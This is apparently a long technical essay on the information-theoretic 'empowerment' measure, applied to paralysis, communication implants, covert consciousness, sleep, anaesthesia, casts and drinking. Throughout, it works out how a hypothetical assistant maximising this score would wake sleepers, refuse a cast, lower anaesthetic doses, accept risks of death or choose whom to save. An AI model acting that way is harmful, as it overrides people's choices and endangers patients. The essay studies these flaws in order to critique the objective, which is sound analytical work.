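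If both people start on a raised landing two cells long, with a drop on every side that only the walker can cross, the walker can still reach 145 cells. The wheelchair user can reach only two, which gives 1 bit, however fast the chair is. If an assistant lays a ramp at the far end of the landing, a wheelchair user moving at walking pace can reach 83 cells and has 6.38 bits. The ramp restores 5.38 of the 6.18 bits lost to the drop, without any change to the person's body. The other 0.80 bit is still lost because there is only one way down.

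Surroundings also affect the empowerment of an agent with no impairment. Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. The taxi always has the same six actions: moving in one of four directions, picking up a passenger and dropping one off. Its empowerment ranges from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits, depending on the situation. It is low in the corners, where walls block some moves, and higher within two steps of a waiting passenger, because the pick-up action works only where the passenger is.

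### What the sensors count

A paralysed person might be able to operate one reliable switch that adds one of two symbols to a screen at each step. After eight steps the screen can show any of 2⁸ = 256 strings. If the sensor reads the screen, the person's empowerment is 8 bits, more than the 7.18 bits of someone who walks for eight steps with a sensor that detects only position. If the model uses the position sensor for both people, the switch user scores zero.

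The 8 bits also depend on the symbols staying on the screen until the last step. If each symbol disappeared after one step, as a spoken sound does, the switch would be worth 1 bit.

Salge and Polani point out that an agent with visual sensors might also care about which views it can reach. They suggest that evolution selects the sensors in animals, since those that register irrelevant things tend to disappear. A robot usually has plenty of sensors, and its designer may want to use only those associated with "capabilities worth preserving". Deciding which human capabilities are worth preserving is a moral judgement, and in this framework the designer makes it by choosing the sensors.

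How much a slow person loses depends on whether the measure counts the places they can reach or the texts they can type. Over 100 steps, a walker has 14.30 bits and a person walking at half speed has 12.32, a loss of about 2 bits. A switch user has 100 bits, and one who takes twice as long over each symbol has 50. An assistant that could restore either speed would therefore gain about 25 times as much by restoring the typing, because each extra symbol doubles the number of possible texts, while each extra step adds only a ring of reachable cells.

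### Measured rates with and without paralysis

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses gather at least a billion. Jiang (2026) explains in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the lower figure counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. Pressing a different key changes the text and adds information, but pressing the same key harder does not. A modeller using the empowerment formula also decides which distinctions count when selecting the sensors.

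Sauerbrei and Pruszynski dispute the estimate, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). They object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which they think carries most of a person's information. The paper also gives a higher rate for speech, about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. Speakers of faster languages convey less information per syllable.

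People with severe paralysis often communicate much more slowly. *Telling tales*, a paper on communication aids, describes systems that highlight rows of symbols one at a time until the user presses a single switch, then highlight the symbols in that row. A user may manage only one or two words per minute. Typing by eye gaze is faster. *Multi-stage gaze-controlled virtual keyboard using eye tracking* cites speeds of 7–15 words per minute for new users and 15–30 with practice.

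Some real aids work like the noisy switch. *Characterizing Computer Access Using a One-Channel EEG Wireless Sensor* cites a camera system that detects deliberate winks with 95% accuracy in two-second windows, at a reported rate of 21.5 bits per minute. At that accuracy each window carries about 0.71 bit, so eight windows carry 5.7 bits, compared with 8 bits for a perfect switch.

Implanted brain–computer interfaces, which record from electrodes in the brain and decode the movements a person attempts, have raised these rates considerably. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes one that turns attempted finger movements into typing on a standard keyboard layout. One of its two users reached 110 characters, or 22 words, per minute with 1.6% of words wrong (Brown University, *Brain computer interface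 enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis*, 2026). The other reached 47 characters per minute (Nature Asia, 2026).

*Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that the faster typist was a man with a spinal cord injury who started at 30–40 characters per minute. His speed rose with practice while the decoder's design stayed the same and its accuracy held steady, so much of the improvement probably came from his own learning. A person's score can therefore recover without any repair to the body. In Tsiokos's simulation, increasing an agent's skill similarly raised its median empowerment from 0.73 to 1.34 bits.

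In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, who had an implant that decodes attempted speech. He used it at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, averaging 56 words per minute, and kept a full-time job. Before the implant, he managed 6.3 words per minute with a head-operated mouse and 6.8 through expert interpreters. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reports that other speech implants had already reached 62 and 78 words per minute in shorter research settings. For comparison, it gives 36 words per minute for typing on a smartphone and 160 for conversation.

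The table converts these speeds to bits, assuming five characters per word and one bit per character, a common rough estimate for English text.

| Means of communication | Words per minute | Bits per second, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Single switch with scanning | 1–2 | 0.1–0.2 |
| Head-operated mouse or expert interpreter | 6.3–6.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Gaze typing, new users | 7–15 | 0.6–1.3 |
| Gaze typing, practised users | 15–30 | 1.3–2.5 |
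| Implant, attempted typing | 22 | 1.8 |
| Smartphone typing | 36 | 3.0 |
| Implant, attempted speech at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |

The estimated rate for conversation is a third of the 39 bits per second measured for speech, because the one-bit estimate discounts predictable words more heavily.

These figures describe people writing ordinary English, whereas empowerment is the maximum rate over all possible messages, including gibberish. The typing implant distinguishes 30 finger movements, so each movement carries up to 4.9 bits. At 110 movements per minute, the limit would be 9 bits per second if the implant made no errors. Its real capacity is probably between 1.8 and 9 bits per second, because the decoder relies partly on a language model that guesses likely words and would garble random strings.

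Measured rates also depend on the test. When Card and colleagues asked the man with ALS to select tiles on a 14-by-14 grid, he achieved 2.90 bits per second with a cursor controlled by the implant and 0.80 with his eyes. On a six-by-six grid with larger tiles, he achieved 1.67 with the implant and 2.59 with his eyes. His score also depends on the trained care partners who had to connect the equipment each day, which took about 20 minutes. He could not use it outside his home. An assistant that scored him only by where he could move his body would give him a score close to zero in all of these conditions.

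Implants are also easy to overrate. Jiang argues that adding electrodes will not raise a person's meaningful output in proportion, because the person still has to form, select and confirm each intention. Brain recordings can also pick up words that someone is reading silently or deliberately holding back. A model that counted these signals as actions would overstate the person's control. Tsiokos demonstrates this error with a simulated system that follows an external schedule. The system has zero empowerment, but appears to have 1 bit if the modeller treats the schedule as the system's own choice. An assistant could make the same error by treating involuntary spasms as chosen actions.

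### Patients who respond only in brain recordings

Some patients with brain injuries can follow instructions without visibly responding. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes the first well-known case, from 2006, when Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. Her brain activity was similar to that of healthy volunteers doing the same.

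Bodien and colleagues later looked for this condition, which clinicians call cognitive motor dissociation, in a much larger group of 353 adults at six centres (*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, 2024). Each patient had a standard bedside examination and either functional MRI, EEG or both. Functional MRI tracks blood flow in the brain, and EEG records electrical activity at the scalp. The researchers gave instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" and looked for a matching response in the recordings.

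Of the 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded in the recordings. These 60 were younger than the others and more likely to have had a traumatic injury. Based on the published percentages, about one in three patients with limited signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, responded in the recordings, compared with about one in five in a coma or vegetative state. *Can she hear me?*, a 2026 discussion of what such patients may experience, gives "up to 1 in 4" for the vegetative group.

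Of the 112 patients who visibly followed commands at the bedside, only 43 (38%) also responded in the recordings. The tasks require several minutes of sustained attention, and the researchers set strict thresholds to avoid false positives. If the tests missed covert responders as often as visible ones, the true share of covert responders among the 241 would be about two-thirds. The study does not establish that the miss rates are equal, so this figure is best read as a reason not to treat a negative scan as proof that a patient cannot follow commands.

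The 25% figure is uncertain for other reasons too. The rate ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tests and recruited patients differently. The long-term patients may also not be typical, because they had survived their injuries and had access to a specialised research centre.

An assistant that models only visible movement would score all 60 of these patients at zero, the same as if they were dead, and would have no reason to keep them alive. Zero may be accurate for what they can do unaided, but it leaves out what they could do with a device that turned their brain activity into answers. Suppose a patient who follows commands could give one reliable yes or no through such a device within the horizon. An assistant that knew only that a patient was unresponsive, and took 25% as the chance of covert responses, would expect 0.25 bit, which is enough to rank the patient's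 survival above their death. Bodien and colleagues warn that failing to identify patients who respond covertly could affect decisions about withdrawing life-sustaining treatment.

The formula measures control and has no term for happiness, relationships or moral standing, so a low score does not mean a low worth or a bad life, though a common objection is that people will read it that way. Salge and Polani cite an experiment in which people associated low empowerment with frustration, but the participants were performing a control task, so the result is weak evidence about living with a disability. The distinction between control and worth is a weaker defence when an assistant uses the score to choose between people. If it can save only one of two people on the grid and maximises their total empowerment, it will save the one with 7.18 bits over the one who moves at half speed and has 5.36.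 To prevent this, the designer has to add a rule for comparing people that does not depend on how many bits each of them has.

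## Sleep, anaesthesia, intoxication and immobilising treatment under the standard formula

Death and many injuries permanently lower a person's empowerment. Sleep, anaesthesia and drunkenness pass within hours, and a plaster cast comes off after some weeks. Endpoint empowerment reflects recovery only if it happens before the horizon ends, so how much a temporary incapacity lowers empowerment depends on how much of the horizon it fills.

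### Where each condition breaks the loop

To respond to a spoken command, a person has to perceive it, be sufficiently aroused, select an action and have a working motor pathway, according to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a review of how anaesthetics act on the brain. An onlooker who sees no response cannot tell which of these is missing. Sleep, anaesthesia, intoxication and immobilising treatment interrupt the perception-action loop at different points.

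| Condition | What fails | How long it lasts | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Sensing and choosing, and in REM sleep most muscles too | Hours | The sleeper's own body, or anyone who makes enough noise |
| General anaesthesia | Sensing, choosing and remembering, and all voluntary movement if the patient has had a muscle relaxant | Usually minutes to hours | The anaesthetist |
| Intoxication | The reliability of actions and senses | Hours | Nobody quickly, since the body has to clear the alcohol |
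| Plaster cast | Some movements | Weeks | A clinician, or anyone with a suitable saw |

REM sleep is the stage with the most vivid dreams. Its paralysis spares the muscles that move the eyes, as *The new science of sleep* explains. Loss of control is part of the purpose of anaesthesia. *Research progress on the depth of anesthesia monitoring based on the electroencephalogram* lists amnesia, pain relief and immobilisation as the elements of anaesthesia.

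The formula alone does not make a sleeper's empowerment zero. Its channel begins at the actions, and Klyubin and colleagues treat the agent as free to take any of them. A person in light sleep has working legs but cannot choose to use them. If the modeller gives the sleeper all the waking actions and measures their effect on the state of the world, the sleeper has 7.18 bits of empowerment at a horizon of eight steps, the same as someone awake.

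But someone in a permanent coma with undamaged muscles would then have 7.18 bits too, and an assistant would have no reason to prevent comas. To make a coma count as a loss, the designer has to include only the actions that a person can select in their present condition. A sleeper or a comatose patient can select only one action, doing nothing, which gives zero bits. The calculations below follow this rule.

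### Losing the start of the horizon

Suppose a person cannot act for the next d steps, and the horizon n is longer than d.

1. During the first d steps, nothing the person does makes any difference. The state at step d is therefore the same for every sequence of actions.
2. The reading at step n depends on that state and on the actions in the remaining n − d steps.
3. The first d actions give no information about the reading, so the mutual information is the same as for the last n − d actions alone.
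4. The largest possible value is the empowerment of someone who starts in the recovered state with a horizon of n − d.

In symbols,

If sleep, anaesthesia, intoxication or immobilising treatment leaves an agent unable to act for the next d steps, the standard formula gives it an n-step empowerment of zero when d is at least n. When d is less than n, its empowerment equals the empowerment it would have over the remaining n − d steps, starting from the state in which it recovers.

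If the person might wake in one of several places, the score is at most the average over those places.

On the grid, a two-step nap costs 1.66 bits at a horizon of four steps and about 0.06 bit at a horizon of 100.

| Horizon n | Able to act throughout | Asleep for the first two steps | Loss on the grid | Loss for the switch user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.70 bits | 0 | 3.70 bits | 2 bits |
| 4 | 5.36 bits | 3.70 bits | 1.66 bits | 2 bits |
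| 8 | 7.18 bits | 6.41 bits | 0.77 bit | 2 bits |
| 16 | 9.09 bits | 8.72 bits | 0.37 bit | 2 bits |
| 100 | 14.30 bits | 14.24 bits | 0.06 bit | 2 bits |

For long horizons, the loss on the grid is about 2.9 × d/n bits. It shrinks as the horizon grows because the number of reachable cells grows slowly, so someone who starts two steps late can reach nearly as many cells as someone who starts on time. The last column is for the paralysed person who types with a single switch. Each step adds one bit for them, so two lost steps remove two bits at any horizon. A longer horizon therefore makes the loss from a nap negligible if the sensors record where the person is, but not if they record what the person has written.

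The incapacity can also come at the end of the horizon. If someone on the grid walks for six steps and then sleeps for two, they stay where they lay down, and they score the same 6.41 bits if the sensor records the state of the world. If the sensor is their own perception, they perceive nothing at step eight and score zero, although they are awake now. At four in the afternoon, an assistant that used this second kind of sensor and an eight-hour horizon would give a score of zero to anyone who will be asleep at midnight.

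When the incapacity lasts at least as long as the horizon, the person scores zero, the same as someone who has died. For example, an assistant with a one-hour horizon might be working in an operating theatre where the patient will be unconscious for three more hours. If the oxygen supply fails, the patient's score is zero whether or not the assistant restores the supply. The assistant has no reason to act until the patient is within an hour of waking, and the patient will have died by then.

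A chance of recovery within the horizon is enough to keep an unconscious patient's score above zero, the score for death. If a patient has a 10% chance of waking after two of four steps, and otherwise stays unconscious past the horizon, the score is 0.37 bit, a tenth of the 3.70 bits it would be if waking then were certain. This holds provided the final reading shows whether they woke.

### Responses during sleep

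Real sleepers retain a little control, so a score of exactly zero is slightly too low for them. In *Real-time dialogue between experimenters and dreamers during REM sleep*, Konkoly, Appel and colleagues (2021) questioned 36 people during REM sleep in laboratories in four countries. The participants had practised answering with eye movements or small facial contractions. When asked what 8 minus 6 was, a 19-year-old participant moved his eyes left and right twice within three seconds.

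He was having a lucid dream, meaning that he knew he was dreaming. Participants signalled that they were in such a dream in 26% of the 57 sessions. The researchers then made 158 attempts to communicate, with these results:

- 18.4% produced a correct answer
- 3.2% produced a wrong answer
- 17.7% produced a signal on which the expert raters disagreed
- 60.1% produced no response.

Six people gave all 29 correct answers. In REM sleep without lucidity, 379 attempts produced one correct answer and one wrong one.

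Türker, Munoz Musat and colleagues (2023) tested ordinary sleep more thoroughly in *Behavioral and brain responses to verbal stimuli*. They studied 27 people with narcolepsy, a disorder that causes daytime sleepiness and often lucid dreams, and 21 healthy volunteers. During naps, the participants heard real and made-up words and had to smile three times for one kind and frown three times for the other. One-minute periods with words alternated with one-minute silences, which showed how often the same movements happened by chance. The table gives the results for the healthy volunteers.

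| State | Responses when words played | Movements in silent minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 78.8% | 1.5% |
| N1 (falling asleep) | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| N2 (light sleep) | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| REM sleep, not lucid | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| N3 (deep sleep) | 0.2% | 0.9% |

Ten healthy volunteers responded often enough in N2 sleep to be scored, and their median accuracy was 84.5%. If smiling and frowning are the two symbols of a noisy channel, each response at that accuracy carries about 0.38 bit. The whole group responded to only 4.7% of words, so the rate is about 0.02 bit per word, compared with 0.54 when awake. This is a rough estimate, because it combines the whole group's response rate with the accuracy of half the group.

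People can respond often and still have little control. The participants with narcolepsy responded to 52.7% of words in lucid REM sleep, but only 65% of their responses were correct, which is not far above chance. The same calculation gives about 0.03 bit per word. In *How sleeping minds decide*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that people with narcolepsy took about 1.4 seconds to identify a real word in lucid REM sleep, against 0.8 when awake, and the share they got right fell from 86% to 77%. As they were falling asleep, they identified real words as quickly and accurately as when awake, and did worse only with made-up ones.

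These small scores also depend on the electrodes the researchers used to detect the smiles, because a smile that nobody records has almost no effect on the world. Healthy volunteers did not report remembering the task afterwards, so a sensor based on their memory would give them a score of zero.

### Responses under anaesthesia

A patient who has had a muscle relaxant cannot respond even if they hear and understand a command. In the isolated forearm technique, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff on one arm so that the relaxant does not reach the hand, then asks the patient to move it.

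*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports on 260 adults at six sites, tested just after doctors inserted a breathing tube. Twelve (4.6%) responded, and five of the 12 squeezed a second time to report pain. In a later study of 338 patients aged 18 to 40, one in ten responded before surgery began, and nearly half of those confirmed that they were in pain, according to the University of Sydney (2022). None of the patients questioned afterwards in either study remembered the episode.

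Older studies found much higher rates. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a review of the anaesthetic ketamine, cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8%) responded at some point. *Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Tellaroli and colleagues, 2018) rated such studies as low quality, with only seven randomised trials, and judged 16 of the 34 drug regimens inadequate. *Making brain monitoring routine* adds that these studies often used low doses deliberately. The figures of 5% to 10% are therefore a better guide to ordinary operations than one in three.

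Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, emphasises that these patients move when told to but rarely of their own accord. In two studies of 300 lightly anaesthetised patients who were not given a muscle relaxant, none responded to a command. He suggests that paralysis arouses the brain, which sends out instructions to move but receives no feedback that the body has moved. If he is right, the forearm results do not apply to patients who can move freely.

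If each responder could give one reliable yes or no, an assistant that knew only the response rates would expect a patient with the cuff on to have 0.05 to 0.10 bit of empowerment. A fully paralysed patient without the cuff has zero.

Pandit says that patients respond to command only at light doses of anaesthetic, and that anaesthetists who see a response increase the dose. By contrast, the chance of a response would give an assistant that controlled the anaesthetic and maximised the patient's score over the next few minutes a reason to reduce the dose, even though nearly half the responders in the two studies reported pain.

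A patient who is awake but completely paralysed under anaesthesia scores zero, the same as one who is properly unconscious, so an assistant maximising the score would have no reason to prevent the awareness. Pandit cites a UK national audit which found that patients became accidentally aware about once in 8,000 anaesthetics with a muscle relaxant and once in 136,000 without. Those who became aware found being unable to move more distressing than pain.

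### Bedtime

An assistant that follows the greedy rule with a one-hour horizon would favour keeping a person awake. Someone awake at 11 p.m. has, say, 3 bits of empowerment, and would have zero, or perhaps 0.02 bit, if they went to sleep, so starting a conversation scores higher than turning down the lights. The same is true at midnight and at 3 a.m., because even a very tired person can do more in the next hour than a sleeping one. If the person falls asleep anyway, the assistant can raise the score by waking them.

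Salge and Polani combine human empowerment with what they call transfer empowerment, the capacity of the channel from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. Including it gives the robot a reason to stay where the human can influence it. A sleeping person's transfer empowerment is also zero, which strengthens the robot's reason to wake them.

With a longer horizon, sleep can score higher than staying awake under the endpoint formula. Suppose each step on the grid is an hour and the horizon is 24 hours. A person who sleeps for eight hours and then walks for 16 has 9.09 bits of empowerment. If staying up would halve their speed, they could make only 12 moves, which gives 8.29 bits, so the assistant would let them sleep. Sleep scores higher whenever staying up would reduce their speed to less than two-thirds of normal.

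A designer can also add up the hourly scores over a day, which measures how much the person can do throughout the day instead of where they can be at the end. The unit is the bit-hour, one bit of empowerment held for one hour. For example, a person's waking empowerment might be 1 bit with no sleep and rise by half a bit for each hour slept, up to 5 bits after eight hours.

| Hours asleep | Empowerment while awake | Hours awake | Total for the day |
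|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 24 | 24 bit-hours |
| 4 | 3 bits | 20 | 60 bit-hours |
| 7 | 4.5 bits | 17 | 76.5 bit-hours |
| 8 | 5 bits | 16 | 80 bit-hours |
| 9 | 5 bits | 15 | 75 bit-hours |
| 10 | 5 bits | 14 | 70 bit-hours |

The assistant now supports eight hours of sleep and counts each further hour as a loss of 5 bit-hours. Lying awake in bed for the ninth hour would not count as a loss, because the score measures what the person could do.

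The assistant may also cut short sleep that does some good. In the table, the eighth hour of sleep adds half a bit to every waking hour. If it added only a quarter of a bit, a person who slept for seven hours would have 4.75 bits in each waking hour, for a total of 17 × 4.75 = 80.75 bit-hours. This is more than the 80 bit-hours after eight hours of sleep, so the assistant would wake the person an hour early. The eighth hour has to add at least 0.29 bit, or about 23% more distinguishable outcomes, to make up for the lost waking hour.

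The result also depends on when the day starts. If the assistant counts from 7 a.m. to 7 a.m., the night comes last and the benefits of sleep fall outside the total. Sleeping then adds nothing, but staying up adds something even at 1 bit an hour, so the assistant would oppose sleep again. The designer can avoid this by starting the day at bedtime or by counting several days.

### Treatment that lowers the score first

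A plaster cast follows the same pattern over a longer period. Suppose an uninjured person has 7.18 bits of empowerment, the figure for eight steps on the grid. While in a cast, they move at half speed and have 5.36 bits. If the break goes untreated, they permanently lose half the places they could reach and have 6.18 bits. These figures are illustrations, not measurements of real fractures.

For six weeks, the cast lowers empowerment by 0.82 bit compared with no treatment, a total loss of 4.9 bit-weeks. After that, empowerment is one bit higher than it would be without treatment, which makes up the loss in about five more weeks, about 11 weeks after treatment starts.

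| Weeks counted | Total with the cast | Total without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32.2 bit-weeks | 37.1 bit-weeks |
| 10 | 60.9 bit-weeks | 61.8 bit-weeks |
| 12 | 75.2 bit-weeks | 74.2 bit-weeks |
| 52 | 362.4 bit-weeks | 321.4 bit-weeks |

An assistant that counts empowerment over only ten weeks refuses the cast, and the person loses one bit for the rest of their life. If the treatment instead required six weeks immobile in bed with zero empowerment, it would take about 43 weeks to break even.

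An assistant with a short planning horizon can also reverse its decision partway through treatment. Suppose it always considers only the next four weeks, and that removing the cast early leaves the person at 6.18 bits permanently. At first, it would remove the cast if it could. Once less than about 2.2 weeks of treatment remain, the gain after treatment outweighs the remaining loss within those four weeks, so the assistant protects the cast.

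Surgery under anaesthetic works similarly, but adds a small risk of death. Suppose an operation raises a person from 6.18 to 7.18 bits after three hours at zero, ignoring recovery time. With no risk of death, the operation breaks even about 21.5 hours after it starts. An illustrative risk of 1 in 100,000 delays this by about five seconds.

Larger risks delay the break-even point surprisingly little. With a 1 in 100 risk of death, the operation breaks even after 23 hours, and with a 1 in 10 risk, after 69 hours. An assistant that counts the next three days would therefore accept a 10% chance of death to gain one bit. Over a very long view it would accept any risk below about 14%, the point at which the expected score after the operation falls to 6.18 bits. Extending the view makes the assistant accept dangerous operations as well as useful ones.

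An assistant whose horizon is shorter than the operation cannot compare the risks of different anaesthetics. The patient will still be unconscious at the horizon, so an anaesthetic with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and one with a 1 in 10 risk both score zero.

Salge and Polani call the time horizon a "critical limitation" and compare the problem to lawmaking, where governments restrict people's freedom in the short term to limit long-term damage, as in environmental policy. They recommend the approach for interactions in which the robot must avoid obstructing someone and the consequences are immediate. They add that the formula allows a longer horizon, but that using one will require methods that work over longer time-scales and several levels of planning. Eleven weeks is about 6.7 million seconds, so an assistant that plans in one-second steps could not evaluate the cast by listing action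 sequences.

### Drinking

A drunk person can still act, so alcohol affects empowerment more like a tremor than like sleep, which removes a fixed number of steps from the horizon. In the tremor example on the grid, a failure rate of 20% cut the person's one-step empowerment from 2.32 bits to 1.20. A rate of 5% leaves 1.94 bits, and 10% leaves 1.65.

As an illustration, with invented hourly error rates of 5%, 10%, 20%, 10% and 5% over a five-hour evening, total empowerment is 8.4 bit-hours, compared with 11.6 for a sober evening. The average error rate of 10% here reduces the total by 28%.

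Severe drunkenness can score lower than unconsciousness. Suppose a drunk person lands at random in any of the five cells on the first step, whatever they try to do, and is sober on the second. Their two-step empowerment is about 1.22 bits, because the random first step obscures the effect of the second. If they had slept through the first step, it would be 2.32 bits. An assistant using this formula would therefore prefer a very drunk person to be unconscious rather than moving at random. This is partly because the open-loop formula exaggerates the effect of noise.

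Salge and Polani point out that when an agent learns how its world works, its modelling errors lower empowerment in the same way as real noise. An assistant that had learned only how a person moves when sober would be bad at predicting how they move when drunk. If it accounted for its uncertainty, it would underestimate how much control the person still had.

### Harmless choices that still count as losses

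Sleep, a cast and an operation can all pay for themselves if the assistant looks far enough ahead, because they leave the person able to do more later. Some temporary incapacity brings no later gain:

- a lie-in by someone who has already slept enough
- a few drinks with friends, if there are no lasting effects
- sedation for a dental filling that the patient could have had with a local anaesthetic
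- a fairground ride that straps people into their seats.

In each case the person ends up with the same abilities as if they had abstained, but has fewer in the meantime. When the assistant adds up scores over time, the loss during the incapacity stays in the total, however long the period. With endpoint empowerment on the grid, the loss shrinks as the horizon grows but never becomes a gain, since a person can always reach fewer cells in n − d steps than in n.

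A maximising assistant acts on any difference, however small, unless acting loses more than it gains. In the sleep example, one lie-in removes only 5 bit-hours from a yearly total of about 29,200, or less than 0.02%, but the assistant will still open the curtains if that involves no loss elsewhere.

Telling the assistant to ignore differences below some threshold would not separate temporary losses from permanent ones, because the score at a single moment does not show whether a loss is permanent. On the grid with a horizon of 100 steps, a threshold of 0.06 bit would allow a two-step nap. It would also allow the permanent loss of 796 of the 20,201 reachable cells, which lowers the score by the same number of bits.

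Some of these penalties are reasonable, because sedated people cannot protect themselves and people who drink sometimes come to harm. But an assistant can already count those dangers through the chance of injury or death, as it does for a person standing near a cliff. The penalty for incapacity is added to this, and applies even when the person is safe.

Being able to drink may add a distinguishable outcome, but getting drunk lowers the score. As with the cliff, the assistant would therefore have a reason to keep alcohol in the house and a reason to distract the person from drinking it. The loss in bits is the same whether the person chose to get drunk or a stranger spiked their drink.

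## Formulas that look past the period of incapacity

Endpoint empowerment falls during sleep because the sleeper wakes with only n − d steps left before the horizon. Other formulas also measure control in bits but account for time differently. To compare them, suppose each step on the grid lasts an hour. A person who can move for 24 hours has 10.23 bits of endpoint empowerment. Sleeping for the first eight hours reduces this to 9.09 bits, a loss of 11%, and death reduces it to zero.

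### Discounting the future

A designer can remove the horizon and give later steps less weight instead. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train assistants with a score of this kind. They call it effective empowerment, and it is the expected value of

Σ γ^t I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ), summed over every step t from now on,

where aₜ is the human's action at step t, sₜ is the state at that step and s⁺ is the state at a random later time. The formula picks the later time from a geometric distribution, in which each further step is γ times as likely as the one before. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, therefore enters twice. It sets how far ahead the effects of an action count, and how much weight each action gets.

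Someone asleep for d steps has only one action at each step, which carries no information, so the terms for those steps are zero. The remaining terms are those of a person who starts in the state where the sleeper wakes, each multiplied by an extra γ^d. The sleeper's score is therefore γ^d times their score on waking.

With the discount factor γ at 0.99 per hour, eight hours of sleep reduce the score by 8%, since 0.99^8 ≈ 0.92. At 0.9 per hour, they reduce it by 57%. Death removes every later term, so it reduces the score by 100% at either setting.

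These percentages also give the largest risk of death that an assistant would accept to keep someone awake, if staying awake did the person no harm. With γ at 0.9 per hour, it would choose a 50% chance of immediate death over eight hours of safe sleep, because the gamble keeps half the score on average and sleep keeps only 43%. With γ at 0.99, it would accept a risk of up to 7.7%. Lowering the acceptable risk to one in a million would require a γ so close to 1 that the average look-ahead was about 900 years.

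The loss also depends on the length of a step. Myers and colleagues use γ = 0.9 in experiments where each step is one move in a simple game. With one-minute steps, the same γ would give the next morning a weight of about 10^−22, so the loss from sleep would be practically as large as the loss from death. Keeping the loss at 8% would require a γ of 0.99983 per minute.

The calculations above cover a single night. With γ at 0.99 per hour, a person who sleeps eight hours in every 24 has, at bedtime, 64% of the score of someone who never sleeps. This figure approaches two-thirds as γ approaches 1, so a γ near 1 makes the loss from one night very small but doesn't remove the loss from sleeping every night.

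Effective empowerment also differs from the standard measure in that it uses the human's actual behaviour instead of the best case over all behaviours, because Myers and colleagues can observe only how the human currently acts. An awake person whose routine is so fixed that each situation determines their next action therefore scores zero, the same as someone asleep or dead.

Myers and colleagues prove that, for γ close to 1, a higher score guarantees the human more success on average across many possible goals. The proof assumes that the human can eventually reach any state. A sleeper can meet this assumption but someone who has died cannot, so the guarantee does not cover a world with permanent death. Their experiments do not test sleep or death. In a cooperative cooking game with a simulated human player, the trained assistant earned 91 points in one kitchen, against 69 for an assistant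 acting at random.

### Counting the whole window

Endpoint empowerment discards everything the person did before the last step except its lasting effects. Shah and colleagues use that form and mention that it generalises to sequences of states. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues adopt such a generalisation, which counts every state in a window of T steps and lets the person react to what they see:

max Σ I(A₁, …, Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁), summed over t from 1 to T.

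The sum inside the maximum is the directed information from actions to states, which James Massey introduced for channels with feedback. Each term measures how much an onlooker who has seen all the earlier states learns from the new state about the person's actions so far. The maximum is taken over every way of acting in which each action may depend on the past but not on the future. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that this maximum is an upper bound on how much a person's behaviour can reveal about their goals.

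An hour asleep adds nothing to the sum, because the onlooker already knows where the sleeper is and the sleeper's one action tells them nothing. Each waking hour on the grid adds log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, so a person who is awake for the full 24 hours has 55.7 bits and one who sleeps for eight has 37.2. The loss is one-third, the fraction of the window spent asleep. This is three times the proportional loss under the endpoint formula, because this formula counts routes rather than places, and the number of routes multiplies by five with every extra hour.

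The loss is the same whether the person sleeps at the start, middle or end of the window. This avoids one fault of the endpoint formula, which gives zero to anyone who will be asleep at the horizon if the sensor is their own perception. But the window can end before the sleeper wakes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues fill the rest of the window after a death by repeating the final state, which adds zero at each step. If the window runs from 7 a.m. to 7 a.m., someone who falls asleep at 11 p.m. gets the same score, 37.2 bits, as someone who dies at that time.

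A short window can also rank a night's sleep below a permanent injury. A person who has lost two of the five actions but never sleeps has 24 × log₂ 3 = 38.0 bits over 24 hours, slightly more than the healthy sleeper. Over 48 hours with a single eight-hour sleep, the healthy person has 92.9 bits and the injured one 76.1. The designer has to choose a window that extends well past the incapacity.

Letting the person react removes an oddity in how the endpoint formula treats drunkenness. That formula gave a person who moved at random for the first of two steps a lower score than one who slept through it. Under trajectory empowerment, the random step adds zero and the sober step adds the full 2.32 bits, because the onlooker has seen where the person landed after the random step, so the drunk person and the sleeper now get the same score.

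The same feature makes the trajectory form at least as large as the endpoint form, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain. A person can always ignore what they see, and the last state is part of the trajectory. With the switch that fails 11% of the time, two presses carry 1.00 bit if both states of the lamp count, compared with 0.91 bit if the person can correct a mistake but only the final state counts.

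### The long-run rate

Dividing trajectory empowerment by the length of the window and letting the window grow without limit gives a rate in bits per hour. The Gilbert–Elliott channel, an engineering model of a channel that keeps failing and recovering, switches at random between a good state and a bad one. *Layered Constructions for Low-Delay Streaming Codes* (2013) uses a version in which every packet sent in the bad state is lost.

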